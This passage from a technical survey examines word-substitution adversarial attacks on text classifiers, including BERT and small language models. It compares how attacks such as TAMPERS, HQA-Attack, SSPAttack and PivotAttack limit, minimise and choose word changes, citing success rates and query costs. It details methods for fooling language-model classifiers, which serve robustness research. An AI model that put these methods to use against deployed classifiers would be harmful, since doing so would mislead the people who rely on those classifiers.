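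In Ni and colleagues' own results, PWWS also changed a different number and share of words depending on the text. Against BERT-type classifiers, it changed an average of 17.9% of the words in AG News items and 6.2% in IMDB reviews. At the average lengths given earlier, 43 and 215 words, that is about 8 and 13 words.

Their other objection, to attacking words in a fixed order, applies to more attacks. If a text has n replaceable words, an attack that works strictly down a ranking can try at most n of the 2^n − 1 possible sets of positions: the top-ranked word, the top two, and so on. In the worked example, which has five replaceable words, the greedy attack can reach 5 of the 31 sets. Those 5 don't include the set containing only "funny", the one-word change that the attack missed.

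Removing the limit does not fix this. TextFooler and PWWS can change any number of words, but they still have to change them in a fixed order. The genetic attack has a limit but no fixed order. Of the seven attacks in Ni and colleagues' comparison, only A2T and BERT-Attack have both a limit and a fixed order.

### When the ceiling is too low

If the limit is too low, an attack fails on texts whose predicted labels it would have flipped with a few more changes. The success rate then depends heavily on the chosen limit, and the classifier may appear more robust than it is.

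Jezabek and Singh measured this effect with WordScoreAttack, which ranks words without querying the classifier. For a task with two labels, each word's score is

log [ P(word | positive) / P(word | negative) ]

where the probabilities come from word frequencies in positive and negative texts. The attack misspells the words most typical of the predicted label, trying up to four misspellings of each and keeping the most damaging, until the label flips or it reaches the ceiling.

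In one experiment, a misspelling attack was run against a BERT classifier on 500 IMDB reviews, 440 (88%) of which the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack. With a limit of ten changed words, accuracy fell to 60.6%, or 58.6% if the attack could also add and remove spaces. With a limit of forty, it fell to 26.6%. The attack therefore flipped about a third of the 440 reviews within ten words and 70% within forty. At least 160 reviews that counted as robust under the ten-word limit were flipped under the forty-word limit. These numbers may not carry over to synonym attacks, but a word limit can lower the measured success rate of any attack that stops once the label flips.

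The same limit can also be tight for one dataset and loose for another, because ten words can be most of the meaningful words in a sentence but only a small part of a long review. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, an attack that changed at most ten words and left spaces alone reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.4% to 42.2%. Its success rate was 54%, compared with 31% on the IMDB reviews.

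A low limit also makes the choice of search method more important. In the worked example, the greedy attack would fail under a limit of two, even though m*(x) is 1.

### When the ceiling is too high

Raising the limit on changed words cannot alter a ranked greedy attack's result on a text whose label it already flipped under the lower limit, because the attack makes the same changes in the same order and stops at the same point. In the invented set of ten texts, raising the limit from four words to ten adds two successes, which increases the average NPW from 2.0 to 3.2. The other seven adversarial texts stay the same.

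This is why BERT-Attack's author called its 40% limit "trivial since most attacks only need a few changes". According to the comment in the TextAttack recipe, the limit was only meant to avoid too many queries on very hard texts. The averages in the previous section support this. BERT-Attack changed about 9 words per IMDB review and 7 per AG News item, where the limit would have allowed about 86 and 17.

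On a text that never flips, the ceiling has a large effect on cost. In the paper's version of BERT-Attack, a 215-word review requires one query for the original text, 215 to rank the words, and up to 48 for each word the attack tries to replace. With a 40% limit, the maximum is

1 + 215 + 86 × 48 = 4,344 queries

Without a limit, the figure is 10,536. Neither figure accounts for stop words, rare words that are split into pieces, or substitutes that the attack rejects before querying.

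A high limit also allows attacks that change the classifier's prediction only after replacing many words. Under a 40% limit, an attack that replaces 80 words of a 215-word review (37%) counts as a success. The similarity threshold then has to ensure that the meaning is preserved, but the recipe's threshold of 0.2 is far below the average similarities given earlier for TextFooler.

In Jezabek and Singh's test, the limit of forty changed words may also have covered a large share of what the classifier read. They trained it on at most 128 tokens per text, where a token is a word or part of a word, so forty words could be a third or more of that input.

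### Rounding on short texts

A percentage limit grows with the length of the text, but it often has to be rounded because an attack can only change whole words. A 10% limit allows 28 changes in a 280-word review. In an 8-word sentence it comes to 0.8 words, which allows no changes if rounded down and one if rounded up.

The code in TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints* rounds up. A nominal 10% limit therefore allows one change in any text of up to ten words and two in an 11-word text. A2T also rounds up, but adds a minimum, so its limit for a text of W words is

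k(W) = max( ⌈0.1 × W⌉, 4 )

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The table compares the three rules, with the resulting share of the text in brackets.

| Words in the text | 10%, rounded down | 10%, rounded up | A2T's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 (0%) | 1 (12.5%) | 4 (50%) |
| 11 | 1 (9%) | 2 (18%) | 4 (36%) |
| 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| 43 | 4 (9%) | 5 (12%) | 5 (12%) |
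| 280 | 28 (10%) | 28 (10%) | 28 (10%) |

The TextAttack code sets a minimum because a percentage limit "might not make sense for very short text". A2T's minimum is four, so its limit is four words for any text of up to 40 words and 10% of the words in longer texts. Calling it a 10% limit is therefore misleading for short texts. In Ni and colleagues' tests, A2T changed an average of 13.4% of the words in SST-2 texts when attacking BERT, which is possible under this rule but would usually break a strict 10% limit.

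Another solution is to remove the short texts, as Liang and colleagues did with SST-2 when testing PivotAttack. The attack starts from a base limit of 10% and adjusts it to the remaining queries. The shortest sentences they kept have eleven tokens, so one change is 9% of the text and fits within the base limit. But they give the average length of SST-2 texts as 8, so the filter excludes a text of average length. Their success rates on SST-2 therefore describe the longer sentences and are weak evidence of how easily the classifier fails on short ones.

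Rounding isn't a problem for long texts, but a percentage limit may be too generous for them. BERT-Attack changed an average of less than 5% of the words in IMDB reviews, under half of what a 10% limit would allow. Its average on AG News was above 10%, so a 10% limit would have ruled out at least some of its successes on that dataset.

### The case for a fixed limit

A fixed limit defines how much an attacker may change, which is part of what security researchers call a threat model. Ebrahimi and colleagues express their limit as an L0 distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ. An attack of r steps produces a text within an L0 distance of r from the original. A fixed limit makes a claim about robustness precise enough to test, and certified guarantees take the same form. A guarantee against d substitutions covers every attack limited to d or fewer substitutions, including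 attacks not yet invented, as long as the guarantee covers the substitutes they use.

A shared limit also makes comparisons fairer. The TextAttack documentation advises against comparing its recipes directly because they have different constraints. A higher success rate could come from a better search, better substitutes or looser limits. In Ni and colleagues' comparison on AG News with a BERT-type classifier, Fraud's Bargain Attack succeeded on 81.9% of texts and A2T on 15.3%. TextAttack's *A2T* recipe has the 10% limit on changed words and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. Fraud's Bargain Attack has no such word limit and can insert and delete words as well as replace them. If A2T ran with its standard settings, much of the gap could come from these different constraints.

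Using the same limit for both attacks would remove one of these differences. The limit would still be harder to meet for some texts than for others, and the two attacks might rank differently at another limit, which is a reason to report success at several limits. Each of those results would still require a fixed limit.

The other advantage of a fixed limit is that it caps how many times an attack runs the model. WordScoreAttack needs no queries to rank the words, so Jezabek and Singh can calculate its maximum number of queries by multiplying the number of words it may change by the number of tries per word. The maximum is 40 queries with a limit of ten words and 160 with a limit of forty, regardless of the text's length. For HotFlip's beam search, the number of passes through the model is proportional to the beam width multiplied by the maximum number of changes.

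Predictable computation matters most in adversarial training, which has to attack many texts while the classifier is still learning. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out that the searches and sentence encoders in earlier attacks took too much computation for this, and their A2T attack is designed to need less. It ranks words by gradient and tries up to 20 substitutes for each. If A2T changes every word it tries but never flips the classifier's prediction, a 200-word text needs at most 400 substitute queries under the 10% limit, compared with 4,000 without it.

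## How can an attack look for the smallest sufficient change?

Instead of setting a word limit in advance, an attacker can make the number of changes part of the search. Let g(S) be the largest fall in the margin that an attack can cause by changing words only at the positions in S, with the option of leaving some of them as they are. One problem fixes the number of changes and asks for the most damage:

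D(k) = max { g(S) : |S| ≤ k }

The other asks for the fewest changes that flip the label, which is m*(x). For a classifier with two labels and a margin of M,

m*(x) = min { |S| : g(S) ≥ M }

An exact answer to the first problem would also solve the second, because m*(x) is the smallest k for which D(k) ≥ M. An attacker could compute D(1), D(2) and so on until one reached the margin. An approximate answer is less useful, because an attack that finds only 90% of the possible damage can miss the margin at m*(x) changes and use more than necessary.

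In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that the first problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the text's length. In their proof, each word of an artificial text stands for a number, which the attack may replace with zero. Finding the replacements that bring the total closest to a target also determines whether some of the numbers add up to exactly that target, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

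### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Greedy search does provably well on the first problem if g has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Adding a position to a set must never gain more than adding it to a smaller part of that set. For any A ⊆ B and any position i outside B,

g(A ∪ {i}) − g(A) ≥ g(B ∪ {i}) − g(B)

The additive model satisfies this condition with equality. Changes that remove overlapping evidence also satisfy it, because the second change adds less once the first is in place. Changes that reinforce each other, like those to "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier example, violate it.

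Suppose a greedy attack has made some of its k changes and is still short of D(k) by some gap. Adding all k positions of the best set would close the gap. Under diminishing returns, the separate gains from those positions add up to at least the gap, so one of them must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy attack takes the position with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. After k steps,

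g(greedy choice) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × D(k) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × D(k)

The guarantee is at least 75% of the best possible damage with two changes, 70% with three, and about 63% with any number. It applies only to a search that reconsiders every position after each change, so it would not cover attacks that rank the words only once, such as TextFooler, even on a submodular classifier.

### Which classifiers the guarantee covers

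Lei and colleagues say g is submodular for two simplified classifiers when damage is measured by the score of a label the attacker chooses. One is a convolutional network that applies filters to windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response and adds these up. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and no permitted substitute may weaken any filter's response. The network must also lack the usual softmax and dropout layers. Returns diminish because once one word triggers a filter strongly, a second word that triggers the same filter adds little.

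The other is a recurrent network that reads the words in order and keeps a single number as its memory. Its weights on the memory and the output must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, so that each further increase in the input adds less to the output. The common activation functions are not concave over their whole range.

The proof for the convolutional network covers fewer cases than the theorem. It is sound for one-word windows with one substitute per word. The proof treats each window as a single unit, but diminishing returns can fail if a window contains two words that the attack changes separately. Suppose a filter responds only to the part of its input above 1, and two substitutes each add 0.8. Either one alone produces no response, but together they produce a response of 0.6. Diminishing returns can also fail when a word has several substitutes,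 because the best one may depend on which other words the attack can change.

Neither theorem covers a transformer such as BERT. Its attention layers let each word affect how the classifier processes the others, its weights can be positive or negative, and word changes can reinforce each other. The theorems don't even cover the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked. Their recurrent network had 512 hidden units instead of one, and their convolutional network still used some dropout during the attacks.

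Their experiments show how much the search method matters. They attacked the convolutional network with three methods that used the same substitutes and could change up to 20% of the words. The simplest method estimates every effect from the gradient at the original text and adds the effects together, so sorting them solves this approximate problem exactly. The second is a greedy search that changes one word at a time. The third, their own, picks the five words with the largest gradients and tries combinations of substitutes for them.

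| Success rate | News articles | Emails | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| One word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Five words together | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

An approximate solution to the real problem therefore worked better than an exact solution to the additive one. Lei and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of changing five words together to dropout, which adds random noise that can hide the effect of a single change. The advantage may therefore be smaller on other classifiers.

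### When greedy search changes one word too many

Even with diminishing returns, greedy search can miss the smallest sufficient change. Suppose a text has a margin of 2.0 and three replaceable words, a, b and c, with these invented effects:

| Words changed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| a | 1.2 |
| b, or c | 1.05 |
| a and b, or a and c | 1.65 |
| b and c | 2.05 |
| a, b and c | 2.1 |

The greedy attack first changes word a, which has the largest effect. Changing b or c next brings it to 1.65, so it must also change the remaining word to pass 2.0. It changes three words, although changing only b and c would have been enough.

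These effects are submodular, and the guarantee holds. With two changes, greedy search reaches 80% of the best possible fall, more than the guaranteed 75%, but 80% of 2.05 is below the margin. For the second problem, by the same argument, the shortfall after j changes is at most M × (1 − 1/m*(x))^j, which is 0.5 after two changes here and 0.25 after three. This bound never reaches zero, so it doesn't guarantee a flip after any particular number of changes.

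The attack can correct the mistake by restoring each original word in turn and checking whether the label stays flipped. Restoring either b or c leaves a fall of 1.65, so the original label returns. Restoring a leaves a fall of 2.05, so the label stays flipped with two changes. Changing a looked best at the start but became unnecessary once the other two words had changed. This check takes three extra queries.

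### TAMPERS: restoring words and searching again

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) built restoration into TAMPERS, a two-stage soft-label attack described in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*.

1. For each content word, the attack collects up to 50 candidates from WordNet and from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. It tries every candidate in the original text and scores the word by the largest fall in the correct label's probability.
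2. It replaces words in order of this score, using the best candidate for each, until the label flips. This gives a first success with K changed words.
3. It restores the lowest-scoring of the K words, then runs a genetic algorithm to look for new substitutes at the other K − 1 positions that keep the label flipped.
4. If that succeeds, it restores the next-lowest word and searches again. At the first failure, it stops and returns the last text that worked.

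The genetic algorithm evolves ten altered texts for up to 100 generations. Each generation keeps the best two and creates the other eight by mixing words from the better half, with occasional random substitutions. TAMPERS can make up for a restored word by choosing stronger substitutes elsewhere, whereas an attack that only restored words would have to keep the substitutes from the first stage.

It is less flexible about positions because it always restores the lowest-ranked word, so the positions it keeps are always the top of the original ranking. In the three-word example, it would restore b or c first, find no way to flip the label with the remaining pair, and stop at three changes without ever testing restoring a.

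Zhao and colleagues tested TAMPERS against BERT on four sentiment datasets. Each cell gives the success rate, then the modification rate.

| Texts | TAMPERS | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.6%, 2.3% | 98.2%, 5.1% | 96.5%, 6.6% | 99.1%, 8.7% |
| Yelp | 95.9%, 4.3% | 94.3%, 7.5% | 93.9%, 6.8% | 94.0%, 10.6% |
| MR | 93.4%, 9.6% | 84.8%, 14.5% | 88.3%, 14.8% | 92.8%, 18.7% |
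| SST-2 | 93.5%, 10.1% | 85.6%, 15.2% | 92.5%, 14.0% | 94.5%, 17.2% |

On IMDB reviews, which averaged 225 words, TAMPERS changed about 5 words and PWWS about 11. On the two datasets of short texts, TAMPERS changed just under two words. It is hard to tell how much restoration contributed to these low counts, because the attacks drew their substitutes from different sources and Zhao and colleagues do not report results for the first stage alone. In one 17-word review, TAMPERS flipped the label by changing "good film" to "harmless film", while PWWS changed two words and the other attacks changed five. "Harmless" is not really a synonym of "good", so TAMPERS probably needed fewer changes partly because its list of substitutes was looser.

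Zhao and colleagues give no query counts, but they acknowledge that the attack needs many queries because the genetic algorithm restarts after each restoration. With their settings, one failed search can take about 800 queries. The first stage can take more, since a review with 100 content words and 50 candidates for each needs 5,000 queries. TAMPERS took 98 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 1,495 for the particle swarm attack and 2,477 for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, both of which search over all the content words.

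### Starting with too many changes

Hard-label attacks such as TextHacker usually flip the label by replacing many words with random synonyms, then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping the label flipped. Once the label has flipped, every restoration provides useful information, because the label either stays flipped or goes back.

The random start changes far more words than necessary. Against a convolutional network, it changed 43.5% of the words in AG News items and 31.0% in IMDB reviews, according to *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A version of the paper's attack that restored original words but chose the remaining synonyms at random reduced these figures to 11.3% and 3.9%. The full attack reduced them to 8.8% and 3.3%, so most of the reduction came from restoring words.

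HQA-Attack tests the changed words one at a time, trying first the restoration that would bring the text closest in meaning to the original. After each successful restoration, it recalculates the order and starts again, and it stops when no single word can go back. With n changed words, this takes at most

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 queries

A random start that changes 31% of a 215-word review leaves about 67 changes, so restoration alone could take up to 2,278 queries.

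### TextHoaxer's sparsity term

Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, made the number of changes part of the objective. Their attack represents an altered text as a matrix P with one row for each word. Row p_i is the shift from the original word's embedding to its substitute's, and the attack splits it into a magnitude γ_i and a direction. Among the texts that keep the label flipped, it tries to minimise

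−λ₁ × sim(x, x′) + λ₂ × Σ ‖p_i‖² + λ₃ × Σ |γ_i|

where sim is the semantic similarity score between the original text x and the altered text x′. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts, and the second penalises substitutes that are far from the words they replace. The third is the sparsity term, intended to limit the number of changed words. The weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The sparsity term is only a substitute for a word count, which has no useful gradient. Halving every magnitude would halve the term, even if the number of changed words stayed the same. Another step affects the count more directly. In each round, TextHoaxer shifts P in a random direction and builds a new text from the original, replacing the words with the largest shifts first. It stops replacing words as soon as the label flips, so the rest keep their original form. It then uses the difference between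 the new text's similarity score and the current one's to decide which way to move P.

With 1,000 queries per text against BERT, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words in MR reviews and 5.2% in IMDB reviews. Maheshwary and colleagues' genetic attack changed 14.5% and 5.6%.

### SSPAttack's removal of unneeded replacements

Liu, Xu and colleagues use a simpler method in *SSPAttack*. After the random start, the attack tries restoring each changed word separately, with all the other changes in place. It lists the words whose restoration leaves the label flipped, ordered by how similar the restored text is to the original. It then restores these words one at a time until the label goes back, and keeps the last text that still flipped it. If it started with all three words changed in the earlier example, only *a* would be on the list, and the attack would find the two-word answer.

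For n changed words, this takes at most about 2n queries, or 134 for the 67 changes above, far fewer than HQA-Attack's worst case. It saves queries by making the list only once, even though each restoration can affect whether the next one is safe. The attack also stops at the first failure, so it may leave unneeded changes further down the list.

SSPAttack then tries to replace each remaining substitute with one closer to the original word. It samples five synonyms to find one that keeps the label flipped, and uses that word to narrow the search through the other synonyms. As it makes these replacements, it rebuilds the text from the original and stops once the label flips, which can remove further changes. It repeats the whole process and returns the text most similar to the original that it found.

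The table gives the modification rates against BERT that each attack's own paper reports.

| Texts | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.9% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| AG News | 15.8% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Yahoo questions | 6.8% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Yelp | 9.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| IMDB | 5.2% | 2.5% | 3.6% |

When the SSPAttack team ran TextHoaxer, their modification rates were within 0.4 percentage points of the published ones, so the first two columns are probably comparable. Success rates don't help in choosing between the three attacks, because all use the same random start and then only look for better versions of a text that already fools the classifier. In the SSPAttack tests, their shared success rate was 98.8% on MR, 97.0% on AG News and 99.9% on IMDB.

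Those rates include every successful attack, no matter how many words it changed. When Yu and colleagues tested TextHacker, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words, and they allowed four synonyms per word instead of 50. Under these rules, TextHoaxer succeeded on 78.8% of IMDB reviews even with 2,000 queries.

TextHacker had an 81.5% success rate and changed 3.4% of the words. It restores original words and tries other substitutes, using earlier query results to estimate which words matter. When Yu and colleagues limited this part of the search to restoring words, the share of words changed rose to 5.3%. Better substitutes can make other changes unnecessary, as in TAMPERS.

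The number of changes that remain also depends on the query budget. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) counted the queries for the random start as part of the budget. With 400 queries per IMDB review against BERT, TextHoaxer changed 14.1% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 17.9%. With 1,000 queries, the figures were 8.8% and 10.1%. HQA-Attack's 10.1% is almost three times the 3.6% in its own paper, perhaps partly because the BERT classifier or the way of counting queries was different. The LBA attack, which chooses its changes by random sampling, changed 4.2% of the words with 400 queries and 3.7% with 1,000.

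### Proving that no smaller change exists

If an attack tests every possible restoration and none keeps the label flipped, each remaining change is necessary as long as the others stay the same, but a different set of changes could still be smaller. Suppose the three-word example had a fourth word, d, with a substitute that lowers the margin by 2.2. Changing d alone would flip the label, so m*(x) would be 1. An attack that started from a, b and c would restore a, find that b and c were both necessary, and stop at two changes.

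SSPAttack and HQA-Attack can make this mistake because they revise only the words that the random start changed. Guo and colleagues criticise greedy attacks for narrowing the set of positions they can use, which can rule out better solutions. LBA can change a restored word again, but it is also limited to the positions from its random start. TextHoaxer can add new positions, but only if a random shift favours them.

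Trying to restore one word at a time can also miss a pair of changes that cancel each other out. Restoring either word alone may bring back the original label, while restoring both would leave the label flipped.

TextHoaxer, SSPAttack and HQA-Attack also have a different goal. They return the flipped text with the highest semantic similarity score, even if they found another with fewer changes. TextHacker is designed to minimise the share of changed words, but its search is random and has a limited number of queries, so it may miss the minimum.

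None of these attacks guarantees that it has found m*(x), except for some very small changes. A one-word change is always the smallest possible, because the classifier labelled the original text correctly. On a task with two labels, a two-word change from TAMPERS is also the smallest possible with its candidates, because its first stage has already tried every single-word change. This may apply to many of its results on short reviews, where it changed just under two words on average.

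When an attack changes more words, it is much harder to prove that fewer changes would not have worked. For the 20-word review discussed earlier, proving that three changes are needed would mean checking that none of the 476,000 rewritings with one or two changes fools the classifier. The alternative is to find a certified lower bound equal to the number of words the attack changed.

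## Can a rule set the limit for each text?

Searching for the smallest sufficient change can take thousands of queries per text. Calculating a limit for each text with a formula takes fewer. Ideally the limit would be close to m*(x), but m*(x) depends on the classifier's margin and the effect of the available substitutes, and an attacker knows neither in advance. Published rules therefore use quantities that are easier to obtain, such as text length, the number of queries left or word saliency.

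### How PivotAttack chooses words

PivotAttack, a hard-label attack that Liang and colleagues released in March 2026, has an explicit formula for its limit. Like *LimeAttack* (2023), it starts from the original text, whereas TextHoaxer and similar attacks start from a heavily altered one. It first looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that holds the predicted label in place. The retention precision of a set of words S is

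p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x)

where z is a copy of the text x that keeps every word in S and randomly masks some of the others. The attack looks for the smallest set whose p_S is likely to be at least 0.85, adding one word at a time. In the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but not often enough. The attack added "character", and the pair passed the threshold.

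Estimating p_S takes queries, so Liang and colleagues treat the choice of words as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in few plays. Each candidate set of words is a machine, and each query with a randomly masked text is a play. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on every candidate's p_S and queries the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. In theory, it picks a set whose p_S is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

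The published settings, δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.9, guarantee only a 15% chance of coming within 0.9 of the best value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost no guarantee. The search still seems to find useful words. Against an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, using random words instead of the pivot set reduced the success rate on Yelp reviews from 16.8% to 13.7%.

Once the attack has a pivot set, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms for each word in the set and gives priority to those that keep the text closest in meaning to the original. If changing the pivot words is not enough, it moves on to other words.

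The size of the pivot set is not an estimate of m*(x). In the earlier example, "A superb film with a wonderful cast", keeping either adjective might be enough to hold the positive label, so the pivot set could be "superb" alone. But m*(x) is 2, because "wonderful" would still support the label if only "superb" were replaced. PivotAttack could still flip the label, since it ranks the remaining words by their retention estimates and would probably try "wonderful" next.

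### The formula for the limit

PivotAttack skips any altered text whose modification rate is above

h = min(h_max, h_base + B / L)

where B is the number of queries left and L is the number of words in the text. Liang and colleagues set h_base to 0.1 but give no value for the ceiling, h_max. They allow 100 queries per text, and the pivot search can use up to 80 of them, which leaves at least 20 for substitutions.

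The table shows the limit for texts of 133 and 18 words, the average lengths of Yelp and MR reviews, before any ceiling applies.

| Queries left | Limit for 133 words | Limit for 18 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25%, 33 words | 121%, the whole text |
| 10 | 18%, 23 words | 66%, 11 words |
| 5 | 14%, 18 words | 38%, 6 words |
| 0 | 10%, 13 words | 10%, 1 word |

With 20 queries left, the limit for the short text reaches any ceiling that h_max could set.

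The formula adds a share of words to a number of queries per word, which are different units. Multiplying by L shows what the sum means in practice:

h × L = 0.1 × L + B

The attack may change up to 10% of the words, plus one more for each query it has left. Liang and colleagues say this limit balances stealth and flexibility, but they don't explain why each remaining query should allow one more word.

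The formula doesn't include the margin or the effects of the substitutes, so two 133-word reviews with 20 queries left get the same limit, even if one needs a single change and the other needs thirty. The number of queries left may depend partly on the text, because the pivot search can end early when a few words clearly determine the label. But those texts probably need few changes, and the formula would give them the highest limits.

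The limit also tightens as the attack proceeds, so most of the initial allowance is unusable. If each changed word takes at least one query, an attack on a 133-word review with 20 queries left can make about 17 changes before it reaches the falling limit, only four more than a fixed 10% limit would allow. A larger query budget nearly removes the limit. If the pivot search uses 400 of 500 queries, the formula sets the limit at 85% for the same review. HQA-Attack instead uses extra queries to restore original words, so a larger budget reduces the number of changes.

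### Does the formula help?

Liang and colleagues tested parts of PivotAttack separately against the LSTM, with 100 queries per text. Each cell gives the success rate, then the modification rate.

| Version | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 16.8%, 1.4% | 50.6%, 5.1% |
| Limit fixed at 10% | 14.4%, 1.4% | 47.2%, 4.8% |
| Random pivot set | 13.7%, 1.4% | 46.0%, 5.2% |
| Random order for non-pivot words | 16.6%, 1.4% | 50.2%, 5.2% |

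With a fixed limit, PivotAttack did 2.4 percentage points worse on Yelp and 3.4 worse on MR, which put it slightly behind the best competing attack on each dataset (TextHacker with 14.5% on Yelp and LimeAttack with 48.3% on MR). The paper doesn't state what limit the competing attacks had.

The modification rates make the Yelp result hard to explain. The formula never goes below 10%, so it can only add successes that change more than 10% of the words. If the other successes stayed the same, the average on Yelp should have risen to at least

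(14.4 × 1.4% + 2.4 × 10%) / 16.8 = 2.6%

but it stayed at 1.4%. Something else probably caused most of the gain, perhaps chance differences in the randomly masked texts. The results are averages over three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed.

The MR figures are more consistent, since the same calculation gives 5.1%, which matches the reported rate. Many MR reviews are so short that a 10% limit allows only one change because of the rounding problem described earlier. Even a slightly higher limit can therefore make a difference.

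Even on MR, the test doesn't show that a separate limit for each text works better than a fixed one. The formula always allows at least as many changes as the 10% limit it replaced, and a fixed limit of 15% or 25%, which Liang and colleagues did not test, might have produced the same gain.

### Results on BERT and small language models

The main tests also covered BERT and two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3-1B. "Zero-shot" means the model classified texts from a prompt, without training on the task. The table gives PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries, followed in brackets by the best rate among seven other hard-label attacks.

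| Victim classifier | Yelp | MR | Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% (9.7%) | 47.5% (41.3%) | 39.7% (39.0%) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% (3.7%) | 32.1% (30.0%) | 46.2% (45.8%) |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1% (14.1%) | 44.1% (43.1%) | 93.5% (93.1%) |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8% (38.6%) | 62.2% (60.3%) | 88.7% (87.5%) |

Most of these leads are small, and on Amazon reviews other attacks did better against BERT and zero-shot Qwen2.5. PivotAttack has a clearer advantage on long texts, where it changes fewer words. Against BERT on Yelp, it changed 1.0% of the words, while HyGloadAttack needed 2.1% for the same success rate. In a text of average length, that is about one word compared with three. On MR, PivotAttack changed 5.9% of the words, slightly more than most of the other attacks.

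The high attack success rates on Yahoo questions are a poor measure of robustness. Before any attack, zero-shot Qwen2.5 classified only 23.7% of the questions correctly among ten topics, and Gemma 3 classified 19.6% correctly. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to 64.0% and halved PivotAttack's success rate.

### Stopping at a similarity threshold

A rule can also let the number of changes follow from their effect on the text's meaning. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, use such a rule in TDOA, an attack on classifiers whose set of labels can vary. The attacker trains a substitute classifier f_s on 50 texts, ranks the words with it and changes them in that order. If x_t is the text after t changes, the attack stops at

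t* = min { t : f_s(x_t) ≠ f_s(x) or sim(x_t, x) ≤ 0.94 }

where sim is the semantic similarity score. This rule responds to the text itself, because a change that greatly alters the meaning uses up more of the allowance than a close synonym does. It cannot respond to the victim classifier's margin, since f_s is a different model. The victim may keep its label when the substitute changes its own, or it may already have changed its label several words earlier.

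On a dataset of emotional tweets, the single-query version of TDOA produced texts with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.98. These averages are above the threshold, which suggests that the attack usually ended when the substitute's label flipped.

### A budget for each token

Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, object that BERT-Attack's fixed budget ignores how sensitive the classifier is to different words. Their version borrows a method from image attacks, which repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error:

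X′ = Clip_ε(X + α × sign(∇_X J))

Here X is the sequence of tokens, J is the classifier's loss, α is the step size, and Clip_ε keeps the total shift within ε. Like the pixel limit in image research, ε limits how far the tokens move, but not how many words change.

Waghela and colleagues say that the budget adapts to each token's importance, its relevance to the context and its semantic significance. They give no formula for combining these factors, and their equation has one ε for the whole text. They also don't explain how to turn shifted token values back into words, which is the main obstacle to using this method on text. Their conclusion lists an adaptive threshold as future work.

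They report a modification rate of 2.9% on IMDB, compared with 4.4% for BERT-Attack. On AG News, the rates are 9.3% and 15.4%. The BERT-Attack rates are identical to those Li and colleagues published, so the two attacks may have been tested on different copies of BERT.

No experiment tests the per-token budget. The closest experiment varies the number of substitutes per word. On IMDB, varying it reduced the average number of queries from 358 to 340, but the classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 8.2% to 9.4%, so the attack became slightly weaker.

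### Selecting words relative to the highest score

Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation*, describe a more definite rule for an attack called SASSP. It scores each word as

c_i = α × s_i + β × a_i

where s_i is a saliency computed from the classifier's gradients and a_i is the average attention that the classifier pays to the word. The attack may change word i if

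c_i ≥ γ × (the highest score in the text)

The number of eligible words therefore differs between texts. Suppose γ is 0.6. If a text's scores are 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 and only one word qualifies. If they are 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35, the threshold is 0.3 and all four qualify. This fits the earlier distinction between a review that depends on one strong word and one whose evidence is spread over several.

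However, the rule does not account for the margin. Doubling every score in a text also doubles the threshold, so the same words qualify. If two reviews had the same pattern of scores, SASSP would select the same number of words in both, even if one had a larger margin and needed more changes.

SASSP builds on CLARE, and the paper compares the two attacks on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. On AG News, SASSP succeeded on 83.4% of texts and changed 3.4% of the words, while CLARE succeeded on 79.1% and changed 6.1%. On Yelp, the figures were 82.6% and 8.7% for SASSP, and 79.7% and 10.3% for CLARE. SASSP also has a new word score and a paraphrase filter, and no experiment isolates the effect of the threshold. The filter can only remove altered texts, so the higher success rate probably comes from how SASSP chooses words, but the new score could account for the whole increase. The paper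 gives no values for α, β or γ, so other researchers cannot reproduce the rule exactly.

### Changing the order under a fixed ceiling

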